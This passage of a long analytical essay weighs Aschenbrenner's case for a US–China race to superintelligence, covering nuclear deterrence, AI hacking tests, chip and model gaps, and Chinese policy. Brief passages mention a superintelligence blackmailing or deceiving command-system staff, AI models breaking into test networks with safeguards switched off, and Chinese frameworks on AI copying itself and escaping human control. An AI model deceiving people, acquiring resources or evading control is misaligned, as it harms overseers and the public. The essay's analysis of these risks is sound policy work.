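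Fearon considers a perfect first strike and a perfect defence separately, but the leading state would use them together, so neither would have to be perfect. If the 99% strike in the earlier example were combined with a defence that stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 63% to about 10%. Smuggled bombs and undersea weapons look like the most robust of his countermeasures because they avoid missile defences entirely. A state could also use them without superintelligence, but it would have to prepare them before the attack.

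**Sabotage of command systems.** The leader might instead hack the networks through which a government orders a launch. Fearon proposes physically separating those systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and protecting the necessary radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that a disabled command system can recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in the meantime, which raises the same difficulties as a physical strike.

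Air gaps are not perfect. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, apparently on USB drives. A superintelligence might also blackmail or deceive the people inside the system, and Fearon admits that he does not know what could be done if it could reliably control their minds. But he objects to arguing on those terms, because no defence can ever count as adequate if one side may give AI any power that physics allows. He likens such debates to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

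Fearon's case seems stronger overall, mainly because the attacker has to defeat every means of retaliation. But his countermeasures assume that the attacker improves gradually enough for the defender to notice and adapt. In an intelligence explosion that lasts about a year, a government might not know that its submarines had become detectable until it was too late to move them. Fearon accepts that better AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a country that has not yet adjusted, but he doubts that a leader would gamble on one, since the gain would rarely justify the risk of losing several cities.

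The countermeasures are also dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign port is harder to guard than one in a silo, and a missile that needs no further contact after launch cannot be called back. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

If Fearon is right, the limits apply to both countries. The United States could not use its lead to force China to give up its most vital interests, and China could not conquer the United States. The CCP could still use superintelligence to make its rule at home permanent, because its citizens have no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's third premise would then support a narrower fear, of a permanent dictatorship in China that could not extend its rule to other nuclear powers.

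### Wars short of conquest

Most wars are fought over limited aims, and in those wars political will matters at least as much as weapons. The United States had better technology than the Taliban in every respect, spent about $2.3 trillion in Afghanistan, and left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. It could have used far more force but did not think its aims justified doing so.

*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that war is a costly form of bargaining, in which somebody has to decide what is worth killing and dying for. AI can gather data, make predictions and aim weapons, but Lindsay argues that choosing goals remains as much a human job as it was in the Bronze Age. He also put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which already looks much too confident. His argument about goals doesn't depend on that forecast, because a superintelligence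 could tell a president how to win a war without settling whether the war was worth fighting.

However, robots would weaken the objection from Afghanistan. Voters tire of wars in which their soldiers die, and fewer would die if robots did the fighting. If robots could police a whole population, as Aschenbrenner fears they would in a dictatorship, they could also hold down an occupied country, which human armies with excellent weapons have often failed to do. An attacker's lack of will would then protect weak countries much less than it does now. It would still protect nuclear powers, because robots would not remove the risk of nuclear retaliation against the attacker's cities.

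A lead could matter a great deal in disputes that are larger than small wars but fall short of the conquest of a great power. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. On balance, he expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. A defender that got AI two years after its attacker would lack that advantage in the meantime.

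### Cyberattacks need no factories

The objections about procurement and production apply much less to hacking. An AI system that can break into an enemy's networks is ready for use as soon as its developers finish training it, and copying it takes no steel or assembly lines. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months relies heavily on this kind of attack, which he thinks might shut down a military that has no superintelligence.

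The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

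The institute's next test, Zero Energy, had no such path. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had modelled likely threats and had their security plans reviewed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

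This supports the idea that months can matter. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so about four months passed between the releases of a model that never got in and one that always did. The Astra models also went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

The test conditions favored the attacker, though, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in full. The network had automated security controls but no security team to notice the intrusion and respond. It was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. The models started without passwords, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict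 help with hacking, though this matters less for a war, since a government would do the same. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Real products have proved harder to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on actual software and hardware the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none rated "elite", the top category. Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers used cheap models and existing tools to find familiar mistakes faster.

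AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so the balance could shift either way. Two months before that report, a senior official at the same agency thought attackers would gain more, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the official's warning and also notes that software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates. Fearon expects the effects to partly cancel out if both countries have similar AI. Each would worry that the other had secretly broken into its systems, and both might hesitate to start a complicated operation.

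A large lead would remove that symmetry. Fearon's biggest concession is that if one country could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least in the short run. It would not need new weapons, because its existing aircraft and missiles would be far more effective against an enemy whose radars and communications had failed. A lead of months could therefore decide a conventional war even if no robot factories had been built.

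Disabling a nuclear arsenal would be far harder than breaking into an unguarded company network, because the attacker would have to stop every submarine crew, bomber base and launch officer of a country that expects an attack. The attacker would also have to act while the damage lasted, without knowing how many weapons could still be fired. A rival that expected such a capability might disperse its weapons and loosen its controls on their use, or strike while its systems still worked.

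## Can China keep up with the United States?

The military value of a lead matters only if the United States has one and could lose it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese AI poorly but warned against assuming China could not compete. Events since then suggest he underestimated Chinese research and overestimated Chinese chipmaking.

### What Aschenbrenner expected

He thought that the best Chinese models were often derivative as well as second-tier. Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, essentially used the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed, and the code for Alibaba's Qwen models often cited Mistral, a French company. China published more AI papers than the United States, but he thought it had produced none of the key breakthroughs of recent years.

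He took China seriously because it could build things and steal things. He accepted that Chinese chips were worse, but thought China could pay the difference. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made with an older process than Nvidia's suppliers used, gave two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's chips. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most 12% of the total (0.2 × 0.6), and tripling it would add at most about 24% to the bill. He left open how many such chips China could make, which he called a critical question.

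He expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has.

He thought the Americans' edge in algorithms could be equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he expected them to lose it unless they improved their security very soon, because a spy could pass on the recipe for a better model in an hour's phone call.

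By his figures, computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year, or ninefold combined. At that rate, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about a year, and a hundredfold advantage to about two years, which is the lead his plan requires.

### DeepSeek and its successors

Aschenbrenner's view of Chinese research was already a little out of date when he published it. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released a model called V2 with a new way of compressing what a model stores about the text it has processed so far, which let the same chips serve many more users. Three months earlier DeepSeek had described a form of reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding good attempts, that needed less computing power. The model tries each problem several times, and the training rewards the attempts that beat the group's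 average. This removes the need for the second large model that older methods used to judge how well an attempt was going.

V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, built on the first of these ideas. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many headlines treated that as the model's full cost, although it left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Still, V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, and Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on better chips to train that model.

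DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, a month later. OpenAI had previewed a similar model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret, while DeepSeek published the method it used for R1. In one experiment, DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The model learned to reason for longer and check its work, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

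DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had shown that such a model was possible. But DeepSeek had to find a working method for itself, which it then made public. This had a large effect on China's position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that V3 came 9.8 months after the first proprietary model to reach its level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and puts R1 130 days behind, or just over four months.

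Other Chinese companies soon reached the same level. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from a testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, rated the Beijing company Moonshot's model as China's most capable in November 2025 and noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were working at their country's frontier. Borrowing between the two countries now went in both directions. In early 2025, a team led from Stanford built a cheap reasoning model called s1 from Alibaba's Qwen.

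The best Chinese models available to the public are no longer second-tier. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of the three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It scored 55 on one widely used index at its launch in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

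### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Most of the figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison roughly measures China's position. Some figures come from Raschka, and others from a general index kept by the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, uses a separate index for hacking. The US government's figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

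| Who measured | What they tested | Model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| NIST | Five fields, including hacking and software | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |

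Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On NIST's tests, some of which are private, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, on problems from one mathematics contest, solving 97% of them to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

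*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and leave bad results out of their announcements. Easy tests also hide differences, since two models that both score nearly 100% look equal.

A gap of eight months can mean a large difference in ability. NIST's testers borrowed a formula from the scoring of school exams:

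chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A statistical model estimated an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every task, on a scale where each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

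The gap between Chinese and American models is wider in hacking than in general ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. One of their tests measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. One likely reason for the wider gap is that an attack involves many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps in 82% of attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time does so in 36%.

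A model that trails by half a year can still do serious harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, 64 days behind when it published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

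None of these figures covers the models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka points out that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap is then

public gap + American holding time − Chinese holding time

where the holding time is how long a company has a model before releasing it. With invented numbers, if American companies hold their models for four months and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of three months becomes a real gap of six. For an intelligence explosion the private gap is the one that counts, because the AI that does the research can stay inside the company that built it. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it is.

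### China has the electricity but lacks the chips

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its flagship chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. Altogether, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Its best chip has half the performance of the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022.

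Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. A simple calculation gives a similar lag. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a 25-fold difference, or about 4.6 doublings, amounts to three and a half years.

The main obstacle is lithography. US export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the densest circuits, and Somala and Bye doubt that China can build its own before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making chips bigger, wiring 8,192 of them together as one system, and eventually stacking circuits on top of one another. Huawei won't stack circuits in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to do so two years earlier with better circuits.

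China is also constrained by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. In 2024 Aschenbrenner was puzzled that China could still buy this memory from abroad. The United States restricted those sales that December. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next chips would use memory it had designed itself, but it still has to produce that memory in large quantities.

Satellite pictures of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia show the effect. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but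 Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even if each one matched an H100, which Cottier and Bye do not think it does, together they would have less computing power than that one American site.

The national imbalance is smaller, because China has Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China therefore has roughly a seventh as much computing power within its borders as the United States.

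Aschenbrenner was right about electricity. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against about 50 in the United States. Much of it was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, but the difference is still very large. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that the build-out could help China narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets China run less energy-efficient chips, but it still lacks enough chips. Aschenbrenner's cost calculation did not address this shortage, which China cannot solve by paying more because nobody can make the missing chips for it.

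Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that China's government plans to invest $532 billion over five years. If the ministry measures capacity in the usual way, its target of 9,800 exaflops equals about ten million H100s. By Somala and Bye's figures, Nvidia will produce more computing capacity than that in 2026 alone. Hart also reports that DeepSeek intends to install 160,000 of Huawei's new chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. At half the computing power of an H100 each, these chips would roughly match the campus that Cottier and Bye studied.

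### How has China stayed so close?

Chinese developers are a few months behind American companies, with a small fraction of their chips. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, a gap of four to eight months amounts to only a two- to fourfold advantage in chips and algorithms combined. The American advantage in chips alone is larger than that. So unless American companies train their best models on a much smaller share of their chips than Chinese developers do, they cannot also have had a tenfold edge in the algorithms behind the models they released.

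Part of the explanation is that Chinese researchers are good. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek's published methods also work for other people, so the company did not merely copy a model and publish a technical report to conceal it.

Chinese developers also benefit from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and can be done through an ordinary customer account. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.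 Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation could help explain why Chinese models do well on familiar questions and worse on private tests, although training on public test questions would produce the same pattern. Distillation does not account for DeepSeek's new architecture. It also does not easily explain how Kimi K3.1 Pro beat three of the leading American models on one index, although Moonshot could have learned from several models at once.

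Aschenbrenner stressed espionage, the explanation with the least public evidence. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets to benefit China, but those secrets concerned AI chips and the systems that run them, not how to build a model. A successful theft might never become public, so the scarcity of public evidence is only weak evidence that spies have failed. It does show that China did not need to steal a finished model to get within months of the frontier.

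Chinese companies also use American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first export controls and could legally sell to China until October 2023. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, adds that Chinese companies use smuggled Nvidia chips and rent others in data centres outside China.

Renting may be China's largest source of computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, at half an H100 each, are equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies get more computing power from foreign data centres than from a full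 year of Huawei's production.

### Have the export controls failed?

*A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025) takes DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as proof that Chinese companies could build advanced models despite the export controls. It argues that the controls damaged chip companies in the United States and allied countries, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and blocked cooperation on safety. Those harms are real, but V3 is poor evidence about the later controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the early rules allowed.

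Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Clark is not neutral, because Anthropic gains from restrictions on its Chinese rivals. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The controls have therefore slowed China without stopping it, and they might have slowed it more if Chinese companies had not been able to rent chips abroad. Washington is now trying to restrict those rentals while still allowing some chip sales to China. The H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, is roughly twice as powerful as Huawei's best. But Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they built up their own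 industry, which he judged to be "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had tightened the rules earlier that week, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but Somala and Bye's estimate of four years supports him. The lack of orders is harder to interpret, because China may be accepting a larger gap now to become independent of American suppliers. A developer that buys from Huawei instead of ordering a better American chip trains its next model more slowly, but its money helps Huawei build better chips later. Opponents of the controls had warned that they would push China towards independence, although Chinese companies might have built their own chips anyway.

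American AI companies also moved against distillation in November, so Chinese developers face several new restrictions at once. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that their models may fall as much as nine months behind, and Parekh gives the same figure. If the gap widens during 2027, it will show that Chinese developers depended on American help, but not which kind of help mattered most.

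### Which mistakes help the case for racing?

Aschenbrenner underrated Chinese research, which made his second premise weaker than it needed to be. China became a serious competitor without the all-out government effort he expected it to need, so anyone who thinks a lead of months could be decisive has more reason to worry than he gave them.

However, the same mistake damages his plan, which called for a lead of about two years. Nothing in the public record comes close to that. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports no gap as wide as ten months, and even the forecasts made after the November restrictions go no higher than nine months. A larger private lead is possible, but it would have to exceed the public one by more than a year.

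Aschenbrenner could reply that the companies never adopted the security he called for, so nobody has tested whether it would produce such a lead. But protecting American secrets would not stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries, or stop customers from training their own models on an American model's answers. To prevent that training, American companies would have to watch their customers much more closely or keep their best models off the market, which would cost them the revenue that pays for the next model.

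His mistake about chips has the opposite effect. China cannot easily make up for the chips it lacks, so export controls are a better way for the United States to widen its lead than he expected. The advantage should also grow once AI does the research, because a country's chips will then determine how many automated researchers it can run and how many experiments they can carry out. Aschenbrenner considered computing power for experiments the most serious bottleneck. Even if China is three months behind in the models people use today, it could fall much further behind during an intelligence explosion.

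But that makes a Chinese victory less likely, and fear of one is the reason for racing. It also weakens his most alarming scenario, in which Chinese spies steal an automated AI researcher and China overtakes the United States. China would need chips to run the stolen system. With a seventh of the American total, it could run far fewer copies than the system's owners, unless it also rented or seized computers elsewhere.

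China's lack of chips matters more if superintelligence arrives soon. If it arrives before 2030, as Aschenbrenner predicted, Huawei will still be about four years behind, and China will lack the advanced chips to use much of its new electricity. If it arrives in the late 2030s, China may have its own lithography machines, and its ability to build power stations quickly could matter much more. Aschenbrenner's warning that China would outbuild the United States is therefore more plausible if superintelligence arrives later than he predicted.

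## Is the Chinese government trying to reach superintelligence first?

China may be able to compete for superintelligence without trying to reach it first. When American officials say that China is in an AI race, they may mean that Chinese companies want to build AGI, that the Chinese state wants to lead the world in AI, or that the state is rushing towards superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's plan responds to the last possibility, which is by far the hardest to prove.

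Founders' statements and spending are good evidence of what their companies want, and government plans and subsidies show whether the state wants to lead in AI. Showing that the state is racing for a decisive advantage would require signs that its leaders expect superintelligence within years and think it would settle the balance of power. A state in such a race would probably also concentrate scarce chips in a few places, direct the best researchers and keep their results secret. China also subsidises electric cars, so large subsidies alone would be weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

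### The companies want AGI

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, which the China newsletter published in April 2025, presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China is racing to AGI. The Believer can cite many statements, including one by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that "Our destination is AGI", and one by Moonshot's chief executive that AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Liang repeated his commitment to investors several times in May 2026, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

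Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a company whose AI could do more than 80% of what people can do would have created the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Other executives were more sceptical. Baidu's Robin Li, for example, said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

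Chinese developers also tend to mean something modest by AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reports that the companies define AGI as AI smart enough to do human work and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but have not taken in the idea of superintelligence.

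The government's intentions may matter less than they seem to, because a company could start an intelligence explosion for ordinary business reasons, without instruction from Beijing. The same post reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".

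### The state wants AI throughout the economy

In its 2017 national AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. AGI had a small place in the plan as a topic for exploratory research, according to the consultancy Sinolytics, which notes that the central government had still not made AGI a formal goal by early 2025.

The best evidence for a change came in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that Party newspapers normally explain such announcements, and that an article in the *People's Daily* a few months later used the phrase in the second sense. The industry ministry then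 included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to have data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth of the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

China's main AI policy today is "AI Plus", which aims to spread the use of AI across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* treats this large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's approach and those of Europe and the United States. A government could meet such targets with cheap, reliable models and without superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to focus on self-reliance in chips and lower costs, and that China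 leads in robots and other physical uses of AI.

Local officials have their own reasons to favor practical uses of AI. Graylin, who advises on technology at the Asia Society, writes that their superiors judge them on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An AI system that helps a local factory serves those aims much better than a research project that might produce results in Beijing.

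The Skeptic's argument from China's small AI budgets has weakened since 2025. It noted then that the Bank of China's trillion-yuan AI programme came to about $28 billion a year, spread over everything from chips to new materials. Planned spending on Stargate, the American data-centre project led by OpenAI, was $100 billion a year. Beijing now plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years, or about $106 billion a year, although the money could still go mostly towards running AI in factories, hospitals and government offices.

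ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. Later specialists have mostly agreed. An article in The Wire China says China "is not presently racing towards AGI", and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. More alarmed American analysts often make a different point. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American security, which could be true whatever Beijing's aims are.

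### Is there a crash programme?

A crash programme would concentrate chips in large clusters. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Instead, the chips went to many small sites, a lot of which stood partly idle. Export controls, which the Believer blamed for the lack of large clusters, do not explain why China scattered the chips it had. The better explanation is that nobody with enough money or authority thought a giant cluster was worth building.

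The government and industry now coordinate more. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects the government to work with the manufacturer SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to allocate new production capacity. He also expects Huawei's big new systems to go first to its own developers, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need all-Chinese equipment. This would give officials a say in who gets the best domestic chips. But that is still far from putting the chips in one project, and Moonshot has reportedly trained on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

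The state also owns more of the industry. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how far start-ups now depend on public money. DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share himself. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, according to *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (The Business Times, 2026). *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (The Information) reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion in October.

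A state shareholder in China could ask for a lot, whatever the partnership agreement says. But these deals look more like support for a national champion than a takeover. Graylin found that companies that plan to expand abroad often resist state investment because foreign customers distrust it. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has asked the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and treat small firms more fairly, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He would be unlikely to ask for this if the government had drafted his laboratory into a national emergency effort.

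The evidence on secrecy is the most mixed. Chinese companies publish their methods and give away their best models, which would be strange in a race for a decisive advantage. Yet the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Executives told Graylin that month that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing. He suggests that they may not have known about the discussions, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the limits may have been narrower than they sounded. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's leading model, so any new limits had not prevented its release.

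### What military and security officials write

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions and controls unmanned weapons. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 of its AI contracts from 2020 and found that the PLA was buying practical tools for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would break, and steering drones. Those contracts predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA wants now.

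More recently, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named the technology contest between great powers as one of six threats to China. He was writing in April in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, in an article summarised by the research firm Trivium China (2026). He also cited the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran as a sign of AI's effect on future warfare. In September he warned that American models such as Claude Mythos could endanger China's critical computer networks.

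Chen's articles are good evidence that senior officials see AI as a matter of national power. But his examples are target recognition, combat decisions and hacking. A government worried about those would want better military AI and stronger computer security, perhaps urgently, but it need not believe that one country could soon overpower all the others.

### Beijing's growing alarm about control

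Chinese officials now discuss one concern associated with superintelligence, the danger that people could lose control of AI. In 2024 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that this concern had spread quickly from a few scientists to senior policy advisers. That July, a Party decision on reform called for a system to oversee AI safety.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how Chinese regulations address this risk. According to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance, future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Rules issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect and block improper behaviour, and to leave the final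 decision to the user.

At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". During his visit to Washington in September, he called for a people-centred approach and joint efforts to prevent misuse, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). On 3 November, the news site ifeng reported, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

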